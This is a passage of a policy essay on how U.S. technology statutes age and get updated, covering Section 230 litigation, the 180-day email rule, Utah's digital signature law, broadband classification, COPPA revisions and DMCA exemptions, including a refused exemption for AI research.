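A year later the Third Circuit answered the question the other way. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of it. The Supreme Court had recently described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The appeals court concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Goldman objects that every online publisher has First Amendment rights in what it selects, so on this reasoning none of them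 could use Section 230, a law that exists to protect publishers. That is a strong objection to the court's logic, but it does not settle the girl's case, in which neither a parent nor the video's maker had chosen to show it to her.

Other plaintiffs avoid the argument about speech by suing over product design. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let more than 3,000 suits against social media companies go forward. It held that Section 230 provides a defense against liability but not immunity from being sued, so Meta and TikTok could not appeal before trial when a judge refused to dismiss the claims. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, argues that early dismissal was the law's most valuable protection, since lawsuits can ruin a small website even if it would eventually win them.

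The ruling depended partly on drafting history. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen observed that the House text said only that states could enforce laws consistent with the section. The conference committee added a sentence about inconsistent laws and called its changes minor, and she doubted that a minor change would include immunity from suit. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, replied that the added sentence provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under such laws, and that Congress meant it to stop litigation. The August 1995 text confirms Nguyen's account of the sequence, but Kosseff has the better reading of the words, because a ban on bringing a case goes further than a protection from liability.

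### Software that writes

The assumption that someone else wrote the words seems to fail outright with generative AI, because no other user has written a chatbot's answer. Wyden and Cox think their law does not protect generative AI, because the protection excludes anyone who creates content even in part, and generative AI "by definition" creates content.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave a Senate committee the same reading in March 2026. Carson argues in *Learning From Section 230* that a company is largely responsible for what its model produces because it selects the training data, adjusts the model and sets the terms on which it runs. He accepts that a website may still be protected for hosting AI-written posts by its users. He wants Congress to confirm all this by statute because the Fourth Circuit showed in *Zeran* how broadly a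 court can read a short text, and he points to a 2023 bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The harder cases will probably mix other people's content with the model's own output, such as when a chatbot faithfully summarizes a defamatory web page or repeats an accusation the user typed in.

The main AI cases in the news in 2026 were mostly about issues other than Section 230. On July 24 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this first stage on ordinary precedents. She also allowed Starbuck to proceed with the theory that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, for which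 his evidence was the chatbot's own output.

OpenAI is defending suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's further arguments that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers one plaintiff's reply on the First Amendment. Defendants may yet persuade a court to apply Section 230 to a chatbot's own output. However, by late 2026 the statute's phrase "in whole or in part" seemed to address that question well, even though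 nobody in the House had raised it.

### Did it succeed?

The case for Section 230 rests mainly on what happened after it passed. Goldman credits the law with helping to start the era in which people online mostly talk to each other instead of receiving broadcasts. He considers its main benefit procedural, because judges could dismiss weak cases quickly, which made it practical for services to set and enforce their own rules. Courts have cited the section in more than 1,700 cases, and many more suits were never filed. Cox lists reviews, instructional videos and tornado victims' searches for relatives among the things that depend on user-created content, and reports that more than 85% of American businesses with websites rely on such content. These examples show that user-created content is useful, but not that it needed a shield as broad as the one in *Zeran*.

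Critics respond that the law has harmed people. Carson describes parents whose children were harmed and who never got to court. At a Justice Department workshop in 2020, according to the notes in *Section 230* (2020), a speaker complained that companies deliberately blind themselves to illegal conduct. The speaker asked whether companies' incentives needed resetting, but granted that the law had benefits.

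Carson's larger complaint is that Congress left no way to correct the law. He says the immunity was so broad that courts never worked out what a platform owes the people it harms, and that states could not try anything else because the law preempted inconsistent state rules. He approves of subsection (c)(2) but suggests judges could have handled the rest without (c)(1). *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999) gives that suggestion some support, since New York's highest court cleared Prodigy of defamation under ordinary state law without relying on Section 230.

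The law changed more than Carson suggests. Courts developed considerable doctrine on when a website helps create unlawful content, beginning with the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision against Roommates.com, and Cox describes several later cases that websites lost. Congress also amended the section in 2018, after a court had protected Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex trafficking. Cox blames that ruling on the plaintiffs' lawyers, who chose not to argue that Backpage helped write the advertisements. Still, the amendment came 22 years after the law and addressed only one kind of harm.

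### An end date

Section 230 has no sunset clause, though members of both parties have tried to add one. In May 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, released a draft bill that would have ended the section after December 31, 2025. They wanted the deadline to force Congress and the technology companies to agree on a replacement. Cox responded in the Wall Street Journal that repeal would kill the internet, according to FIRE, a free-speech group that interviewed him. The draft did not become law.

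In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the section two years after enactment. In testimony the following March, Carson urged Congress to sunset the section. Section 230 was still in force in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit interpreted it.

Strong defenders probably kept Section 230 alive for a long time, but Goldman, one of its firmest supporters, thinks they no longer do. He wrote in February 2026 that no politically powerful group still defends the section in public, and that a repeal bill would pass by overwhelming margins if it came to a vote. The section now seems to survive because it has no end date, so its critics have to agree on a replacement before anything changes, and they disagree. Some want platforms to remove more content and others want them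 to remove less, and Wyden and Cox observe that their proposals would all but cancel each other out.

Some of the law has probably lasted because it was right. Cox says he was responding to the impossibility of checking everything users post, not protecting an infant industry. His floor speech does include a wish to "help it along", but the volume of posts was a real problem in 1995 and has grown enormously since. AI that can read every post may eventually ease that problem. As CEPA points out, the European Union adopted a similar protection in 2000 and kept it in the Digital Services Act. In 2010 Congress relied on Section 230 in a law that limits the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments in American courts.

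Those comparisons do not support the Fourth Circuit's broad reading of the section. The European rule protects a host only until it learns of illegal material and fails to act, which is close to the distributor rule that *Zeran* rejected. American copyright law has worked similarly since 1998, and video-sharing services grew up under it, though they also take down lawful material when someone complains. Both approaches have drawbacks, and Congress has never had to vote on which should apply to a defamatory post that a service knows about.

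## What happens when a statute names the technology of its day?

The negotiators who finished Section 230 took out the words "via modem", so no court has had to decide whether the law covers an office network or a wireless phone. Drafters of other laws from the period included details that later went out of date. A federal privacy law of 1986 gave email full protection for only 180 days, a Utah law of 1995 chose one method of signing documents by computer, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 sorted communications services into two kinds. The damage varied a lot, and the telecommunications law went out of date even though its main definitions named hardly any technology.

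### Email older than 180 days

The 1986 law was itself written to fix an outdated one. The Wiretap Act of 1968 protected only transmissions that carried a human voice. When a hacker objected to the monitoring of his intrusion, a federal appeals court ruled in 1978 that the act did not apply because computer data made no sound. Senator Patrick Leahy called the surveillance laws "hopelessly out of date" when he introduced the replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*.

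Email needed its own statute because the Constitution seemed to protect it only weakly against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court had held that people lose that protection for information they reveal to a third party, and an email sits on a company's computer. *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (Kerr, 2004) describes the act as a statutory substitute for the constitutional protection. Congress built it around the two services that computer users typically bought at the time. An "electronic communication service" let people send and receive messages. A "remote computing service" stored files or processed data for customers such as hospitals and banks, for whom computing was expensive.

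Investigators needed a search warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause, to read a message that an email company had held in temporary storage for 180 days or less. For an older message, or anything held by a remote computing service, they could instead use a subpoena, or a court order that required them to show only that the material was relevant to an investigation. They had to notify the customer, but could delay the notice in some circumstances.

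The time limit was based on the assumption that storing email was expensive. Kerr recalls in *The Next Generation Privacy Act* (2013) that people in the 1980s typically downloaded a message to their own computer, and the email company then deleted its copy to save space. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 99-541* (1986) said that providers often kept copies for about three months. A message still on the server after six months had therefore been kept about twice as long as was common, and its owner had presumably forgotten it. The Intercept's *Email Privacy Bill Passes House Unanimously* (2016) quotes Kevin Yoder, a Kansas Republican who later led an effort to change the rule, as saying the drafters had treated such mail as abandoned, "like trash on a street corner".

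Then storage became almost free. A gigabyte cost about $85,000 in 1984 and about five cents in 2011, by Kerr's figures. The free webmail services of the late 1990s offered about two megabytes, so people still had to delete emails. By 2012 Gmail offered 5,000 times as much, and a typical user kept more than 17,000 emails there. People now kept nearly everything they had written for more than 180 days and so lost the stronger protection, although Congress had not changed the statute.

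The service categories caused trouble too. The Justice Department traditionally held that an email company stopped acting as a communication service once the customer opened a message, and was then merely storing a file. On that view, the weaker rules covered opened mail, and the act did not protect it on most university systems because those systems did not serve the public. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court disagreed and gave opened email the stronger protection. Kerr thought the court's reasoning implausible, but the ruling was the governing law where Yahoo and Hotmail were based. Search engines, which did not exist in 1986, may fall outside both categories. Google argued in a 2006 case that they do remote computing, while Kerr thinks the act leaves a person's search history unprotected.

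The wider structure also ended up backwards. Congress had put its strictest rules on live wiretaps because so little communication stayed in storage. In 2011, federal and state investigators reported 2,092 wiretap orders for telephones and four specifically for internet communications. In the second half of 2012, Google alone received 1,896 warrants for the contents of accounts. Kerr concedes that encryption explains part of the gap, since a message may be encrypted in transit but readable in storage. In 2004 he had called the act a sound approach that was a bit outdated. Nine years later he was outlining what Congress might write if it repealed the act entirely.

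### A court moves first

Steven Warshak's company sold Enzyte, a supplement that supposedly enhanced male sexual performance, and charged many customers for further shipments they had not agreed to. In October 2004 the government asked his email provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future messages and not to tell him. His account normally deleted each message from the server once he had opened it, as the drafters of the 1986 statute had expected, so the copies existed only because the government had asked for them. Investigators then obtained about 27,000 emails with a subpoena and a court order, but no warrant. Warshak did not learn of this until May 2006.

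The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Warshak* (2010) held that the Constitution requires the government to get a warrant before obtaining the contents of someone's email from a provider. The court compared the provider to a post office. A mail carrier could open a letter, and a maid can enter a hotel room, but the sender and the guest still keep their privacy against the police. The Supreme Court had allowed investigators to obtain bank records without a warrant, but a bank is the intended recipient of a deposit slip, while Warshak's email provider, NuVox, was not the intended recipient of his messages. The court held the 1986 act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read email without a warrant. The emails could still be used as evidence against Warshak because the agents had relied on the act in good faith.

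That ruling binds courts in only four states, though the number of warrants Google was receiving two years later suggests the practice had spread well beyond them. Congress was slower. A speaker at a 2013 House hearing, *ECPA (Part I)*, compared the 1986 law to a national highway policy from the 19th century. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, brought a bill to the floor in April 2016. He told members that computer storage in 1986 had been "finite and expensive", according to the Congressional Record's *Email Privacy Act* (2016). The bill required a warrant regardless of a message's age, the kind of service that held it, or whether anyone had opened it.

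The House passed the Email Privacy Act by 419 votes to 0, and the bill reached the Senate the next day, according to ProPublica. It stopped in the Senate Judiciary Committee, where members offered amendments that could have undone the compromise, according to Next TV's *House Passes Email Privacy Act*. The House passed the bill again in the next Congress, but it still did not become law. McCutcheon (2024) lists versions of the bill going back to 2013.

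The unanimous vote hid some disagreement. John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House committee, noted that the bill made no exception for civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had wanted the government to notify people whose email it read. A court had also already dealt with the worst of the problem, which probably gave senators little reason to compromise. The 180-day rule is still in the statute, but investigators mostly cannot use it, an arrangement Congress never chose.

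Some parts of the statute aged better than others. Calabrese (2015), testifying to the House Judiciary Committee, pointed out that "electronic communication service" was aimed at early email but now covers text messages and social networks. The drafters had defined that service by what it let people do. The 180-day threshold and the assumption that a company held a message either to deliver it or to store it failed worst.

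### Signing documents in Utah

Utah made a more specific choice in 1995, with milder consequences. The Utah Digital Signature Act aimed to make electronic documents legally binding through public-key encryption. A signer has two linked numbers, called keys, one private and one public. Software uses the private key to compute a code from the document. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the code came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the document since.

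This check cannot show who owns the keys. *Misplaced Priorities*, a law review article on the act, describes the system Utah created to fill this gap. "Certification authorities" would confirm people's identities and issue certificates linking each person to a public key. Strangers could look up the certificates in online databases called repositories. The state offered licenses to these authorities, and FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* notes that much later legislation on the subject also relied on licensing.

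The act drew attention long before it had users. Deseret News' *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World* reported in 1996 that half a dozen more governments, along with Fortune 500 companies, had asked Utah officials about it. One supporter, Danielson, told Government Technology that large national banks would certify the riskiest transactions for a high fee, while a corner body shop might sell a $250 key.

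That market did not develop. In 2000 the legislature changed "shall" to "may", so the state's own corporations division no longer had to act as a certification authority (Utah Legislature, 2000). A blog post, *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005), said repealing the act, as planned, would be no great loss because nobody was using it, and suggested putting a digital signature on every driver's license instead. The governor signed the repeal in March 2006, and it took effect on May 1, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*.

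Congress had taken a much simpler approach in the E-SIGN Act of 2000.

| | Utah Digital Signature Act (1995) | E-SIGN Act (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a signature | A code made with public-key encryption | Any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with intent to sign |
| Who vouches for the signer | A certification authority, with an optional state license | Nobody in particular |
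| Legal effect | Certain digital signatures bind the signer as ink would | A signature does not lose its legal effect solely because it is electronic, but private parties need not agree to use one |
| New machinery | Licenses, audits and repositories | None |
| Fate | Repealed in 2006 | In force |

E-SIGN has covered typed names, clicks on an "I agree" button and signatures drawn with a finger on a phone, none of which Utah's drafters had planned for. But the comparison is a little too favorable to Congress, because Utah was trying to settle how to prove who signed, and E-SIGN leaves that open. If someone denies having clicked the button, a court has to weigh the evidence, much as it would with a disputed signature in ink.

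Public-key certificates, the technology Utah picked, now secure ordinary websites, and browsers check them automatically. Browser makers decide which certification authorities to trust, and they need no license from Utah to do so. Utah was right about the mathematics but overestimated demand, since few people wanted to pay for a certified identity in order to sign a contract. The error did little damage because the act was optional and anyone could go on using paper.

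### Two kinds of service

The Telecommunications Act defines "telecommunications" as carrying information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user specifies. A company that sells this to the public provides a "telecommunications service", regardless of the facilities it uses. An "information service" offers a way to generate, store, process or retrieve information by means of telecommunications. According to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, a telecommunications service can face the extensive duties of a common carrier, such as serving all customers on reasonable terms, while the FCC may regulate an information service only lightly.

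In 1996 most people could tell a telecommunications service from an information service by looking at their bills. The telephone company carried the call, and America Online or Prodigy supplied the online service it connected to. A broadband company sells the line and the internet access together, so it plausibly provides both, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not say how to classify a company that does.

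The FCC decided in 2002 that internet access over cable was an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider that wanted to use the cable companies' lines, challenged the decision. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three, because it found the statute ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because he thought cable companies were clearly offering telecommunications. He compared them to a pizzeria that delivers but denies offering delivery.

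The classification then began to follow presidential elections. In 2014 an appeals court told the FCC that it could not impose the core of net neutrality, the requirement to treat all traffic alike, on companies it had classified as information services. So in 2015, under President Obama, the FCC moved broadband into the telecommunications category. It voted to move broadband back in December 2017 under President Trump, effective in 2018, and returned it to the telecommunications category in April 2024 under President Biden. The commissioners appear to have decided which rules they wanted before choosing the definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that courts had upheld the earlier changes by deferring to the agency.

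In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, which had also decided Warshak's case, ruled that broadband is an information service. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) notes that the ruling also covers mobile internet access. According to Davis Polk, the judges first had to consider whether the *Brand X* decision bound them. *Brand X* left them free to look for the best reading, because the Supreme Court had decided in 2005 only that the FCC's view was permissible.

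*Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules* (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, 2025), a law firm's summary, says the ruling ended the agency's "vacillations". That benefits companies that build networks over decades. *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (EPIC, 2025) counts the decision as a serious loss. EPIC, a privacy group, had supported the 2024 rules because they would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' locations without consent. Both assessments are probably right. The ruling settled broadband's legal category although Congress had never voted on how to regulate broadband, and state net neutrality laws remain in force, so providers still face different rules in different places.

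The act's rules on local telephone networks became outdated in a simpler way. In 1996 one company usually owned the only telephone wire into a home. Congress assumed that rivals could not afford to lay another, so it required these companies to connect with competitors, let them resell service, and lease them parts of the network, such as the wire or the switches that route calls. The two sides spent years in court over which parts had to be shared and at what price. Meanwhile, cable companies began to carry phone calls on the second wire they already had into most homes, and mobile phones needed no wire. By 2005 the FCC had decided that the old companies no longer had to lease their switches to rivals serving ordinary households. Congress had let the agency decide which parts rivals needed, so the duty to share could shrink without a new law. The act gave the FCC no comparable guidance on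 when broadband should change category.

### The case against neutral wording

By the mid-2000s, European scholars were questioning the usual conclusion from such cases, that laws should be technology-neutral. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, criticizes the idea in a book about popular one-liners in technology policy. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, finds that people use the term in several conflicting senses and asks whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. The term might mean that a rule does not mention a device, that it treats competing devices equally, or that it will still work in twenty years. The Telecommunications Act did well in the first sense and badly in the last.

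Kamecke and Koerber (2008) argue for the second meaning in the context of telecommunications rules. They say nobody can tell whether a policy is neutral without an economic analysis of its effects, because the principle is meant to let the market pick the winning technology. On their view, a law could avoid naming any product and still favor one.

General wording also moves decisions from legislators to judges. American copyright law is deliberately general so that Congress will not have to revise it for each new machine. It gives owners the right to transmit a performance to the public by "any device or process". In 2014 the Supreme Court applied those words to Aereo, a company that rented each subscriber a tiny antenna for watching broadcast television online. Six justices thought Aereo was close enough to a cable company to need permission, and three did not. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*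 (Greenberg, 2016) challenges this approach to copyright. A reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the criticism but attributes some of the errors to judges who did not apply the neutral rule faithfully. If so, better judges would help, but legislators also have a reason to avoid rules that only unusually good judges can apply well.

General rules can also be hard on companies. Maxwell (2015) observes in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* that a firm can easily understand an order to install a certain component, while a rule that sets only a result can leave it "guessing", and small firms have the most trouble. Some regulations address this by listing examples of compliant technology while allowing others. The safe harbors of the Communications Decency Act worked in much the same way, but without an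 agency to approve new methods.

Neutral wording can also hide a choice about which period to use as a baseline. Governments often say that new technology should not change their power to listen in on conversations. The blog Unenumerated (2005) objects that the result depends on the baseline, and that governments tend to pick the age of copper wires and central telephone exchanges, when tapping a line was easiest. If the baseline were the era when the Fourth Amendment was written, the same principle would allow much less surveillance.

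Paul Ohm, a law professor, has defended surveillance laws that name particular technologies, partly because a law that visibly goes out of date brings legislators back to reconsider it. The Stored Communications Act is weak support for this argument. Its 180-day rule was plainly obsolete, and 419 representatives voted to remove it, but it stayed. Specific laws do fail more visibly, which helped in Utah, where nobody lost anything from repeal. That visibility helps less when the obsolete rule gives someone an advantage, as the 180-day rule did for investigators.

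Courts can sometimes apply even specific wording to technology it doesn't name. Leenes recalls that the Dutch Supreme Court once extended a law protecting property to electricity. It reasoned that the law's purpose was to protect what a person owns, and that electricity can be controlled, accumulated and sold like other assets. But the Sixth Circuit looked for the best meaning of the words when it read the Telecommunications Act in 2025, and American drafters can no longer count on a court or an agency to stretch a statute's wording.

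### Testing a definition

A drafter could test a definition before it becomes law by imagining that the facts have changed. For example, the price of whatever the rule measures might fall a thousandfold, or one company might start selling both of the things that the rule keeps apart. The drafter could then ask who would lose a right or escape a duty without anyone having decided that they should, and who could fix that without another law.

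The 180-day rule fails the first part of the test badly, and its drafters had some chance of foreseeing this. By Kerr's account, storage costs fell tenfold about every four years over three decades. At that rate they would have fallen a thousandfold between 1986 and about 1998, roughly when free webmail became popular. People who kept their email lost protection by default, and no agency could change the 180-day limit. The 1996 definitions fail the second part, and the merger of telephone and internet companies was already foreseeable when Congress wrote them. Utah's act would have failed commercially under almost any test, but people who ignored it lost nothing when it failed. E-SIGN passes because it relies on so few assumptions. Some AI laws set a threshold as a number of computing operations, and a legislature should put such a threshold through the same test before adopting it.

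The test can expose a bad guess about a trend, but it would not have led drafters in 1986 to anticipate the search engine, which nobody could have expected them to define. A statute needs a default rule for services its drafters can't foresee. The Stored Communications Act protects only the two kinds of service it lists, so anything its drafters failed to imagine starts out with no protection. They could have protected all private messages and files that a company holds for someone else, and then listed the exceptions.

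## Which ways of updating a statute without new legislation worked?

In 1998 Congress could not list every kind of personal data that later devices would collect, but it could let officials update the rules as new kinds appeared. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) power to write and revise detailed rules, and the FTC kept its children's privacy rule fairly current within the limits Congress had fixed in the text. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act required officials to reconsider exceptions every three years. The Telecommunications Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to review its own rules on a schedule, but the FCC's reviews of media ownership mostly produced lawsuits. The act also required the FCC to stop applying parts of the statute that were no longer needed, a power called forbearance.

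| Device | What prompts a change | Who decides | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's privacy rule | The FTC opens a review | FTC commissioners | The age limit of 13 and the "actual knowledge" test |
| Copyright exemptions (section 1201) | A petition, every three years | The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights | The ban on supplying lock-breaking tools, and all other laws and contracts |
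| FCC rule reviews | The calendar: every two years for telecommunications, every four for media ownership | FCC commissioners, then the courts | The statute's own definitions and the national cap on television ownership |
| Forbearance | A company's petition, or the FCC's own initiative | The FCC, or nobody if it misses the deadline | A service's legal category, and any new duty |

### Children's privacy

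The children's law began with an FTC survey of websites. FindLaw reported in advance that the agency planned to cover 200 sites from Yahooligans (Yahoo's directory for children), the 100 busiest sites on the Web, and 900 others, with extra weight on financial services and travel. In March 1998 the staff surveyed over 1,400 sites, 212 of them aimed at children.

The FTC reported to Congress that June that at least 85% of the sites collected personal information. Only 14% of the random sample of commercial sites gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of the children's sites, 89% collected personal information. Tech Monitor reported that 23% of them told children to ask a parent first and fewer than 8% notified parents.

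This was much better evidence than Rimm's study of pornography three years earlier, because the FTC had sampled the sites that Congress was thinking of regulating. The commissioners cited the survey in September when they testified for the Senate bill, and Congress passed the law four months after the report. But the survey could not show whether parents would bother to give consent, or how a site would know that a visitor was a child.

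In the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, Congress left some of the updating to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The act requires "verifiable parental consent", which it defines as any reasonable effort to obtain consent, considering the technology available. It also lists types of personal information, such as names, home addresses and telephone numbers, and lets the FTC add any other identifier that it decides would let someone contact a particular person.

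The FTC's first children's privacy rule, which took effect in April 2000, let sites that kept children's data to themselves get parents' consent by email if they took a further step to confirm it. The FTC planned to withdraw this option in 2002 because it expected better ways of checking identity to be common by then. They weren't, so it postponed the date and in 2006 decided to keep the option indefinitely. No agency had the power to revise the 180-day email rule in this way.

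The FTC has made two large revisions since then.

- In 2013 it added photographs, video and voice recordings of children, precise location, and "persistent identifiers" such as the cookies that recognize a browser from one visit to the next. It also extended the rule to advertising networks and plug-ins that knowingly collect data on children's sites.
- In 2025 it added biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints, required separate parental consent before a company passes children's data to most third parties, and barred companies from keeping the data indefinitely. Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* (2025) notes that the FTC also added mobile phone numbers to the contact details that the rule covers, and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply.

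Neither revision was quick. The FTC opened the first in 2010, ahead of its usual schedule, because children had started using smartphones. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it opened the second in 2019 with questions about educational technology and voice-controlled devices, and the final version left out the educational provisions. The commissioners approved the text on January 16, 2025, but President Trump froze unpublished rules four days later (Keller and Heckman, *FTC Finalizes Updates to Children’s Privacy Rule…Again*, 2025). The new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted for the rule but criticized its timing and some details (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Publishes Finalized Children Data Privacy Rule Amendments*, 2025). He published it that April.

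The evidence had also become narrower. The abstract of the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) attributes the amendments to public comments and the agency's enforcement experience. These sources are useful, but they reflect people who chose to comment and companies the FTC chose to pursue, so they are not a sample of the market.

Two parts of the law have not changed since 1998, because Congress wrote them into the statute. The first is the definition of a child as a person under 13. Edward Markey, who sponsored the House bill, has said he wanted a higher age and accepted 13 as a compromise. The second is the rule that a site not directed at children has duties only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's information. This rule avoided the problem that defeated the indecency ban, because sites do not have to work out a stranger's age. But it also gave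 general-audience services a reason not to find out. A social network can forbid under-13s in its terms, ask for a birth date, and accept whatever date the child enters. The FTC considered a looser test during its reviews but kept the existing one because Congress had chosen it. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have raised the age to 17 and changed the knowledge test, but the House did not pass it.

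### Exceptions to the ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to break a technical lock, such as encryption on a DVD, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote in a few permanent exceptions, for example for encryption research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the original draft had no way of adding others except by passing another law. The House Commerce Committee worried that a flat ban would stop people from using works in ways copyright allows, and so Congress added a "fail-safe" procedure that could waive the ban for three years at a time. (How the industries negotiated the rest of the act is a separate story.)

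Each cycle opens with petitions. The Office groups the new ones into classes, takes three rounds of written comments and holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, then recommends a rule to the Librarian of Congress, who issues it. In the ninth cycle, the Office received 38 petitions for renewal and 11 for new or wider exemptions, and 41 people from 19 groups spoke over three days of hearings (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

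The first cycle, in 2000, produced two exemptions, one of which let people inspect the lists of websites that filtering software blocked. The ninth produced over two dozen. Until 2018, supporters had to prove the case for each exemption again in every cycle, but now the Copyright Office renews an exemption on a short petition if nobody raises a meaningful objection. Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026) describes asking in August to renew an exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use other companies' materials. Nobody opposed the request. In October the Office said it would renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents objected to that one, so its supporters must make their case again.

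The drawback is that an exemption ends unless somebody asks to renew it. In the ninth cycle, nobody filed to renew the exemption that let players with physical disabilities use alternative controllers for video games.

Petitioners must also show that the ban is harming them now or probably will within three years. They can rely on future harm alone only in extraordinary circumstances, and the Office does not use the proceeding to settle new questions about fair use. These are reasonable limits on an unelected official who is suspending a statute, but they also make the procedure slow to respond to new technology, where the evidence is thinnest and the law least settled.

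The best-known failure involved mobile phones that carriers had locked so that they worked only on the carrier's own network. The Librarian had exempted unlocking in 2006 and 2010. In October 2012 the Librarian ended the exemption for phones bought from late January 2013 onward, partly because carriers and manufacturers were by then selling many unlocked phones. More than 114,000 people signed a White House petition against the change, and the White House agreed with them. Congress passed a law restoring the 2010 exemption, and President Obama signed it on August 1, 2014.

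Congress took about a year and a half to reverse one narrow decision that hardly anyone defended, and it restored only a temporary exemption for unlocking. The Librarian had to consider the exemption again in the next cycle, and in 2015 renewed it and extended it to tablets and other devices.

### Research on generative AI

In the 2024 cycle, researchers asked for an exemption to test whether generative AI systems are trustworthy, for example by checking whether they produce biased or infringing material. Companies suspend accounts and limit use when they see testing that breaks their terms. The NTIA supported the request, but the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it and the Librarian agreed.

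Perlmutter found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own services, and that neither the account rules nor the safeguards in question worked as the kind of lock section 1201 protects. Nor did the record show that anyone had given up a study for fear of being sued under that section. The Office therefore had nothing to exempt, though one of its officials told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a statement about the underlying policy (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Perlmutter thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Ritti (2024), in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, quotes the Office as calling section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy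 issues with new technologies".

That reading of the statute seems right, and it partly helped the researchers, because the Office had said in writing that section 1201 does not cover what they described. But a court could disagree, and an exemption would have protected them if one did. An exemption would not have given them access, because the Librarian can suspend only the ban on breaking locks. A company could still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. The Librarian also cannot suspend the separate ban on supplying tools that break locks, so a person may have a right to break a lock but no lawful way to buy the tools.

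The people who decide may change too. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian and the Register, Perlmutter, who sued. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would remove the Copyright Office from the Library's supervision and make the Register a presidential appointee. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, objects that this would make an already influential office more political.

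### Takedown notices

Section 512 of the same act has no such procedure. It protects an online service from damages for what its users copy if the service removes material promptly after a copyright owner's notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. In 1998 this meant people writing to one another about particular files. By 2020 copyright owners, mostly using software, had asked Google alone to remove several billion links.

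The Copyright Office studied the section for more than four years and reported in May 2020 that the balance Congress had struck was "tilted askew" against copyright owners. It thought courts had read several conditions too generously to online services, including what counts as knowing about infringement and how firm a policy on repeat infringers must be. It proposed that Congress clarify the conditions rather than rewrite the system. Critics answered that the Office had given more weight to copyright owners' difficulties than to the mistaken removal of users' lawful posts. Congress has not amended the section in response.

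The statute contains something like an updating clause, which requires services to accommodate "standard technical measures" for identifying or protecting works if copyright owners and services develop them together by broad consensus. No measure has ever qualified. Owners and services had opposite interests in an agreement, and the statute gave no official the power to choose for them. YouTube built its own matching system, which scans uploads and lets owners block a video or take its advertising revenue. That system probably handles far more of the site's copyright disputes than the statutory process does, under rules that YouTube writes.

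### The FCC's scheduled reviews

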